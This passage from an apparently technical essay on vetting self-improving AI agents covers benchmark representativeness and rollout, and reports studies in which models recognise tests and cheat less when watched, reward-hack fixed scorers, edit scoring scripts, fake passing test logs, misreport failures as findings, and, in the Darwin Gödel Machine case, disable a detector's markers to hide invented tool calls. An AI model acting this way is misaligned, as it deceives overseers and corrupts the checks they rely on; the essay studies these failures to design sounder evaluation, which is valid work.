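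The 21 tasks provide some evidence that CHASE improved on the original harness, since the 95% interval for its gain in the usual format runs from 1.9 to 22.9 points. But they are too few to show that CHASE withstands format changes better than HarnessEvolve. An evaluator would need about 250 tasks, with five attempts each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a lost gain of 4.8 points, and would need more if the effect varies between tasks as much as the development results suggest.

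Zhu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for CHASE, but it is far too weak to help here. It applies only if some combination of the listed changes would remove every shortcut. Even then, the bound on the lost gain includes a margin for sampling error of

√( 8 ln(4m/α) / n )

where m is the number of formats, including the usual one, n is the number of tasks in the final test, and α/2 is the permitted chance of error. With two formats, 21 tasks and α at 5%, the margin is 139 points on a 100-point scale. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000 tasks.

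## When test tasks differ from real use

An agent can keep its gain on new tasks and formats and still disappoint the company that installs it, because the company's work may not resemble the benchmark. A test is representative if it matches real use in its mix of tasks, its conditions and its standard of success. The conditions include the time limit, the available tools, the size of the project, and whether a user can answer questions. The standard of success is what counts as good enough work, such as passing automatic tests or satisfying the engineer who will maintain the code.

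### The wrong mix of tasks

Suppose a proposer adds an instruction to change as few lines as possible. The coding agent's success rate on bug fixes rises by 10 points because it breaks less of the surrounding code, but its success rate on new features falls by 5 points. The benchmark consists of 80% bug fixes and 20% new features. At the company that uses the agent, the shares are 30% and 70%:

gain on the benchmark = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7 points

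gain at the company = 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points

The loop would promote the candidate and give the company a slightly worse agent, no matter how many tasks the benchmark had. The instruction helps wherever bug fixes make up more than a third of the work, so whether it improves the agent depends on the company.

Rankings of real models also depend on the mix of tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to 164 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored lower, 164 to 167. A newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which its makers expect AI to be most valuable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on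 GDPx* but call it bad at software engineering. A team that wants a coding agent would learn little from either overall ranking.

Even a benchmark that contains only programming can have the wrong mix of tasks. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known Python projects, and it's unclear how well the scores carry over to private code. The benchmark also includes only fixes that came with changes to the project's own tests, which leaves out work that programmers do without writing tests.

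The wrong mix of tasks can also hide a gain. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. It randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Some developers stayed out of the study or held tasks back. Others were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR concluded that these choices had biased the measured speedup downward.

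### What reweighting can and can't correct

If the company knows its own mix of tasks, it can correct the benchmark result by weighting each task by its type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test. In the example, a bug fix counts 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 times and a new feature 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 times. The weighted average gain is −0.5 points, which matches the result in real use.

The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on a few tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, the 20 new features account for 70% of the result. If the two versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks of each type, the standard error of the gain rises from 4.4 to 7.1 points. The company could get it back to 4.4 by expanding the test to about 260 tasks in the old proportions, or by adding only feature requests.

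Reweighting doesn't work for task types that are missing from the test. Suppose a fifth of the company's work is moving data between databases, and the benchmark has no such tasks. Their weight would be 0.2 divided by zero. If the rest of the work keeps its proportions, it contributes −0.4 points to the overall gain, and the database work contributes a fifth of its own unknown gain. If the change could raise or lower success on database work by as much as 20 points, the overall gain is between −4.4 and +3.6 points. Narrowing that range requires testing the change on some database tasks.

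Reweighting also depends on how we define the types of task. It assumes that the bug fixes in the test are like the company's bug fixes, but a short fix in a famous Python library may have little in common with a fix in an undocumented private program. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer tasks in each. The mix of tasks can also change after a release, since people tend to give a better agent different work. METR saw a similar problem in its experiment, where access to AI changed which tasks developers chose to do, so time saved was no longer a good measure of value gained.

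### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

Reweighting the test tasks cannot correct a wrong standard of success. In open-source software, a project's maintainers review each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the main code. Most coding benchmarks replace this review with automatic tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it was ready to merge, using a small set of tasks from open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points at 95% confidence). METR's staff reviewed some of the agent's work by hand and found none that was ready to merge. To qualify, a submission had to have no problems with its core functionality, documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests, and its code could not be needlessly long or fragile.

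In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by AI models as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers also reviewed human pull requests that the projects had in fact merged, without knowing which ones these were. They accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, so some of their objections were a matter of taste or mood. After METR adjusted for this, the models' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions.

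The study has some limits. The maintainers may have guessed which pull requests came from an AI, since models make characteristic mistakes. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, so part of the gap comes from the conditions of the test. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

METR found signs that the merge rate had risen more slowly than the pass rate from older models to newer ones, though it was less sure of this trend. If the trend is real, the automatic tests overstate improvement as well as ability, which could distort a loop's comparison of candidate and incumbent in a way that a constant gap between the two rates wouldn't.

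Newer models score much higher under demanding standards, but earlier scores were very low. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's results for FrontierCode, which requires code to meet the standards of a production codebase. Fable 5 solved 29.3% of the hardest tasks, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks in these benchmarks are also difficult in themselves, so we can't tell from the low scores how many points are lost to the stricter standard.

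Automatic tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests, and OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them to check one particular change. A model that solves the problem in another valid way may therefore fail. A self-modification loop that relies on such tests would reject some real improvements and reward candidates for guessing the original programmer's solution.

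### Work that Epoch AI graded by hand

Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them its own work and grading them as it would grade an employee. The October 2026 round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

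Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, so the result doesn't mean the models were two thirds of the way to a finished job. They may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. An automatic check that the experiment ran and the report existed would have passed this work.

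The following month, Hong (2026) compared newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center. GPT-6 Astra had also averaged 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, the update brought no visible gain on this work.

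Hand grading is slow, so the number of tasks is small. With 11 tasks, and a gap between the two models that varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is then probably not luck, though the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30. The result also reflects the needs of one research organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports anecdotal evidence that agrees with Epoch's results. Users found the model extremely capable at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted.

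Hong found that the models preferred their own work to better work by humans. A loop that used such a model as its scorer would promote candidates by the wrong standard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that passed almost every check but was still a mistake. People designed and approved the change, but vetting in an automatic loop can fail in the same way.

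The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

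Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company then gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test. Based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, these users seemed to like it.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related issues, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It chose to trust the favourable results from all its other tests over the vague doubts of a few experts.

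The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback.

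The A/B test in this case involved real users with real requests, so the mix of tasks and the conditions were about right. Its standard of success was wrong, because people often like an answer that flatters them. Worse, the ratings served both as a reward in training and as evidence in the test, and if training teaches a model to seek approval, a test that measures approval can't reveal the harm.

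Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, announce small updates, and list their known limitations. A self-modification loop that accepts changes based on a single score can't take a tester's unease into account, so it would need a person with the power to stop a promotion, or at least delay it.

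### From the sandbox to full use

Software companies rarely move a new version straight from the sandbox to all users. They usually go through some of these steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The candidate gets copies of real requests, but users see only the incumbent's answers | Crashes, high costs, slow or very different answers on the real mix of tasks | How users react, and the effects of actions that the candidate may not really take |
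| Release to a small share of users | About 1% of users get the candidate | Frequent failures that appear only in real use, while few people are exposed | Rare failures and slow ones |
| Live comparison | Chance decides which version each user gets, and the team compares the results | Changes in anything that the team measures | Harms that nobody measures or that users like |
| Automatic rollback | A program restores the incumbent if a measure crosses a limit | Sudden, measurable failures, within minutes | The same things as the live comparison, and damage already done |

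A shadow run solves the task-mix problem because the requests are real. But a coding agent works in many steps, each of which depends on the last. If the candidate asks a question, it gets no reply, because the user never sees the question. If it tries to change a shared file, the shadow system has to simulate the change.

A team can avoid some of these difficulties by replaying finished cases whose outcome it knows. DoorDash, a delivery company, tests its automatic code reviewer on 105 old pull requests and checks whether it finds the real problems in them. The company's own system found 504 problems, while a simpler setup with a single model found 164. DoorDash built this test because a reviewer that makes only safe, obvious comments can get good ratings and acceptance rates while missing important issues.

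Live comparisons can also mislead when users share their work. If half the engineers at a company use a candidate that writes confusing code, the other half still have to read that code. Both groups slow down, so the difference between them is smaller than the harm the candidate causes. Assigning versions to whole teams or projects reduces this effect but leaves fewer units to compare.

Looser rollback limits cause fewer false alarms but let more real problems through. If a team watches 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless updates will trigger a rollback. In the GPT-4o case, a rule tied to user ratings probably wouldn't have triggered a rollback, because the ratings had looked good.

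### Rare and slow harms

A small release is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in N sessions on average, a team needs about 3N sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose a candidate deletes a user's files in one session out of 100,000, and the product has a million sessions a day. With 1% of users on the candidate, the team would need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. After a full release, deletions would happen about ten times a day.

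This assumes that a single case is enough to identify the cause. If the incumbent also deletes files, in one of every 10,000 sessions, and the candidate does so twice as often, one case is not informative. The team would need about 235,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the same rate of sessions, that would take more than three weeks, which is longer than most teams wait for an ordinary update.

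Tests can also miss harms that take months to appear. Code that is hard to maintain works well on the day of the release, and the problems appear months later when somebody tries to change it. A loop that promotes one candidate a week goes through 26 versions in half a year, so it will be difficult to tell which of them caused the trouble. One remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for months and compare them with everyone else. This comparison includes slow effects, but it only measures the combined effect of all the promotions, and the users in that group miss any real improvements.

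In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would include a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would allow four to six such generations a year. If the model were in limited use during the wait, that would be enough time to find the one-in-100,000 failure above, but not the code that becomes a burden after six months. The proposal concerns large jumps in ability, so a loop that makes many small promotions might never trigger it.

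### When a model can tell a test from real use

All these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would on an identical task in real use. Current models often recognise tests, and some of them behave differently when they do. Let q be the share of tests that a model recognises. If it cheats at one rate when it recognises a test and at another in real use, the measured rate is

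q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate in real use)

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks in real use and on 5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure a cheating rate of 17.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 7.5%, even though the model still cheats on 30% of tasks in real use. A loop that selects for good behaviour in tests could therefore end up selecting for the ability to recognise them.

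Anthropic regularly measures this ability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the latest measurement. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

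A model's written output reveals only a small part of its suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises figures, based on a different measure, from the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test but its text didn't mention it, while the text mentioned it in only 1.1% of turns. Someone reading only the text would have missed about 85% of the clear cases.

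Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. cheema's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure measures how often recognition played a part in some choice, but not whether the choice was important.

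A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models, in about 10% of attempts compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it exploited a flawed scorer on a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap.

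peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The 27-point drop comes from a single task, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work this out. There is also evidence of milder effects. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June 2026 system card that in coding environments that invite cheating, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. It changed how the model presented its work, for instance with more hedging, but not the code itself.

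Sometimes a model recognizes tests too easily for the results to be useful. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios were meant to tempt the model into blackmail and other crimes, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation.

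Evaluators can measure the effect of recognising a test by running the same tasks with and without a hint that they are a test, as peralice did, and comparing how much the results change for the candidate and the incumbent. They can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from recorded real requests. Shadow runs are also harder to recognise, as long as the candidate doesn't notice that its actions have no consequences.

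## When the system can alter its own tests or scores

Some self-modifying agents can change their tests, the scoring program or the log of the results. Their scores can then rise even though the agents work no better than before.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The score could mislead in three ways:

1. The agent writes its own tests. It forgets leap years in both the repair and the tests, so every test passes.
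2. The agent exploits a fixed test. All the tests use dates in 2025, and the repair works only for that year.
3. The agent changes how results are judged or recorded. It edits the scoring script, and tests that crash no longer count as failures.

None of these cases requires an intention to cheat. Forgetting leap years is an ordinary mistake, the repair may fit 2025 because the agent had no other examples, and the agent may have edited the script only to get rid of error messages. A loop that selects by score would promote the candidate in all three cases.

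### Tests that share the program's mistakes

Agents often write their own tests because people can't write new ones after every edit. These tests help with debugging, but an agent that misunderstands something can make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering simulation programs that agents finished and submitted but that failed an independent benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

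Tests that a system writes for itself can also be incomplete. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a standard tool for building software. It passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features, which took about another week to add.

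Sometimes tests are also too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 automatic checks that included requirements the task didn't justify, such as requiring a bug fix to be in a particular file. The models that wrote the checks had also tested them, but in eight cases they tried only solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. A loop that used such a check would reject valid improvements.

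A strong agent with precise instructions may avoid most of these problems. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the agent's final programs passed every hidden test, but its own tests had a gap. When the researchers planted a fault in one program, all of the agent's tests still passed, while an independent verifier found the fault. This gap does no harm at first, but a self-improvement loop keeps editing the program and might later introduce the same fault, which the agent's tests would miss.

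### Ten rounds of writing both the program and its tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the models could change both the program and its tests. The researchers measured real performance separately in 30 complete games per run. These games differed slightly from what the model had seen, for example by sometimes repeating an action.

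On Breakout, a game of clearing bricks with a ball and paddle, GPT-5.5 ended with a self-score of 1.00, which means its programs passed all their own tests. Their average real score was 7.4. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference is 30.5.

Across seven models and five games, all 35 self-scores were at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. On Pong, the programs from six of the seven models lost every point.

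A self-score of 1.00 means only that a model's program passed whatever its tests checked, not that the model claimed to play like a human. But the loop used only this score to decide which programs to keep, so it also lost good ones it had already found. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the self-score stayed near 1.00.

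Restricting how the models could change their tests didn't help much. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of the six models in this comparison did worse on Breakout than with no rule.

### A limit on checks that use only visible evidence

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on how well any check can work if it uses only evidence that the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the check rejects a candidate that is at least as good as the incumbent, and β the chance that it accepts a worse one. Then

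α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ is the distribution of the visible evidence for candidates that are at least as good, and P₋ is the distribution for worse ones. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution for both groups, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

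The check accepts good candidates with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. Because acceptance depends on the evidence, the difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, can't exceed TV. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's tests, and 98% of good candidates and 93% of bad ones pass. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' results is then 0.05, so the rates of rejecting good candidates and accepting bad ones must add up to at least 95%. Accepting every candidate that passes would reject 2% of the good ones and accept 93% of the bad ones. A stricter threshold could accept fewer bad candidates only by rejecting more good ones.

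The bound leaves open that some self-written tests are more informative than this. If only 10% of bad candidates passed, TV would be 0.88 and the same rule would work well. The same calculation applies to a hidden test, so it helps only if its results differ between good and bad candidates.

### How SEAL works

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). It adds a hidden audit, a fixed set of test games that the agent can neither see nor change. Each round has five steps:

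1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. SEAL rejects them if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The agent's tests produce a self-score. SEAL records it but doesn't use it for the decision.
3. The audit runs the incumbent and the candidate on the hidden games and gives them scores b and c.
4. SEAL accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|). Here ρ is the share of the incumbent's score that the candidate may lose, and δ_min is an allowance in points that applies when the score is small.
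5. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. After a rejection, the old program and the old tests both stay in place.

The single bit of feedback limits how much the agent can learn about the audit, as in the Ladder. The final measurement of real performance uses other games, so the loop can't overfit to it.

Because SEAL rejects only clear regressions, it can accept a candidate that is slightly worse. With invented settings of 10% for ρ and 1 point for δ_min, a candidate that scores 18 could replace an incumbent that scores 20. The next candidate would need only 16.2. Ten such replacements in a row would bring the score below 7, even though each was within the limit. Also comparing candidates with the best earlier version would prevent this.

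### What SEAL achieved

The table gives the average real score on Breakout over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Model | No gate | Own tests decide | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
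| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no gate. If SEAL made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The size of the improvement is much less certain. For Gemini, even the worst SEAL run must have beaten the best run with no gate, but for Doubao the best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart.

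Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five models and left the sixth unchanged. Doubao accounts for more than half of the total drop, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. This is some evidence for keeping the scores hidden, but three runs per model are too few to measure the benefit.

The runs in the table didn't all test the same number of candidates, so Guo and colleagues also compared three of the methods with equal numbers, using four of the models. The average real score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the gate, and 15.4 with SEAL. Using the agent's own tests therefore gave about four fifths of SEAL's gain over no gate without a hidden audit, apparently because both methods could keep an old program instead of overwriting it. From a run's best score to its final score, the average drop was 6.9 points with no gate, 0.5 with the agent's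 own tests, and 0.4 with SEAL.

Given this result, the hidden audit seems less important than it does in the table, though Guo and colleagues call the comparison a pilot. Across three other games, SEAL raised the final score in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and lowered it in one.

The hidden audit can also be wrong. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It rejected all 19 later candidates, which kept the real score from falling further but didn't restore the better program.

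### Exploiting a test that stays fixed

Making the tests and scorer read-only prevents an agent from editing them, but the agent can still exploit their weaknesses. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three prediction tasks with a read-only scorer. The public test data contained patterns that could raise the score but were missing from a hidden test set. In two tasks the agents could also make honest predictions, but in the third there was nothing else to learn.

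Judges classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A rule in the prompt against reward hacking reduced the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking the agents to assess whether each experiment was valid made no clear difference.

In the two tasks with an honest solution, every run that the judges classified as hacking had a larger prediction error on the hidden data. The judges knew the hidden results, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

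The judges included in the 57.1% any solution whose gain depended on the public test, even if ordinary optimization had produced it, so the figure isn't a rate of deliberate cheating. One shortcut was to look up earlier results for the same user or device, which could be useful to a company that keeps serving the same users. The agents usually noticed the shortcut but didn't necessarily consider it illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%.

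The rate also depends heavily on the task. Prasad and colleagues had first tried a setup called autoresearch, in which agents improve the training of a small language model. They found no clear cheating there, even when they pressured the agents with unrealistic targets.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent failure when researchers use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs against a fixed scoring function. A language model that reviewed the scoring functions beforehand caught many common weaknesses, but the search often found others.

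### Changing the scorer

In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents training machine learning models could edit the scoring program. When the prompt asked only for a better result, the agents changed the scoring process in half of the runs. They never tried to read the held-out data during training.

When a clean copy outside the agents' workspace did the scoring, these edits no longer affected the result. The protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. In separate runs with scripted attacks, protecting only the scorer or only the held-out data left the other exposed, while protecting both stopped all the attacks.

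The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The two language models were small and old, and any change to the scoring process counted, whatever its purpose. Atinafu and Cohen also ran two types of agent equally often, so the rate may be exactly one half because one type made all the changes.

A change to a scorer can be a legitimate repair. In the eight-day run of Srikanth and colleagues, one task's scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed. The agent added a patch that confined the failure to that case. This made the score more accurate, but it could also make the comparison with the incumbent unfair, because the incumbent's score came from the broken script. Someone should check such a repair, then retest both versions with the repaired script.

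### An audit of published runs

In an August 2026 audit, researchers searched for tampering in the published runs of four self-improving systems and one automated research system. They first classified edits by which of five functional parts of the harness they affect, including execution, recording and evaluation, and which of seven obligations they break. The obligations include acting only with authorisation, following the set procedure, keeping results traceable to their source, leaving nothing out, and representing results faithfully.

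The researchers planted known tampering edits and similar harmless ones in real code changes to test how well language models could tell them apart. They then used one of these models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to examine the published runs. It flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 18.3% of the iterations of AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 of the flagged problems, some of them from the first ten iterations.

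False alarms alone could produce rates like those reported for the two systems. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless ones. That error rate is low for one edit, but an iteration can contain many. If the errors are independent, an iteration with three harmless edits has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 15 has a 62% chance.

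This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers made the planted harmless edits resemble tampering. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. The researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand, but the true rates could still be well above or below the reported ones.

The audit can also count an edit as tampering because it makes a record incomplete, even if the edit doesn't raise the score. Recording accounted for 30% of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a larger share than in the other systems. The agents' SWE-bench scores came from private tests that they never saw, so changing their own logs wouldn't have raised those scores directly. It could still have misled the proposer, which uses the logs to choose the next change.

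Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents and wrote that the changes mainly improved coding. The audit is consistent with this, because an edit can drop part of a log without being malicious. But it suggests that looking only for malice can miss changes that make results less trustworthy.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

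Zhang and colleagues documented a clear case of tampering in a separate experiment. They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool use when its context was very long. For example, instead of running a program's tests, it wrote a false log showing that they had all passed. Sakana AI explains that this log then became part of the model's context, so the model later treated its code as having passed.

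Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to see if it could solve this problem. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point for showing no invented tool use and another for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's code add special markers to its record of each real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call.

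Agent 96 in the archive averaged 1.67 points. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as removing invented tool results from the model's text. Removing these false results keeps them from misleading the model later, though it may also seem like hiding the problem.

Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still invent tool calls without being detected. A loop that promoted the highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress.

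A larger test wouldn't have corrected this ranking, because the detector would have failed on every task. The researchers found the problem by reading the code changes in the archive. That is feasible with 150 agents, but a loop that makes thousands of changes would need automatic checks, which can also miss problems.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, which helped only partly. They found that such cases were more common when the code was visible. But the detector relied on markers from code that the agents could edit, so the agents could disable it without seeing how it worked.

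### What must lie outside the system's reach

A comparison is trustworthy only if the candidate can't change the tests, the scorer, the records that the scorer uses, or the acceptance rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and maintaining its archive were outside the agents' code, but its hallucination detector still failed because the agents controlled the records it used.

A coding agent can be tested on a separate machine that holds the tests and the scorer. That machine should also run the program that compares scores and promotes candidates, and store the program's settings and its count of used error budget. Code outside the agent can carry out the tool calls and write the log, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account. The agent can still write tests for debugging, as long as they aren't used to decide whether the loop accepts its work.

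Formal proofs need the same protection. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with computer-checked guarantees and warns that an agent that can weaken a theorem or add an assumption could pass the check without improving the system.

The scorer can change over time. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes a loop for robots in which the system may update the judge it uses for training, while a separate, sealed judge selects which versions to keep. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the judges that guide the search improve together with the agents. Each judge stays fixed for a period, after which a new judge can replace it only if it does better on held-out examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because they are no longer comparable.

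In this system, the agents can edit the judges' code, but not the program that scores the judges or the one that runs the search. The best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out software tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. These percentages are consistent with a test of 112 tasks. If the test was that size, the lead was eight tasks and could be due to chance.

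Letting the judges change also corrected a bias. In the fixed-evaluation search, the AI reviewer of scientific papers accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, but was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer.

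## What a single test score leaves out

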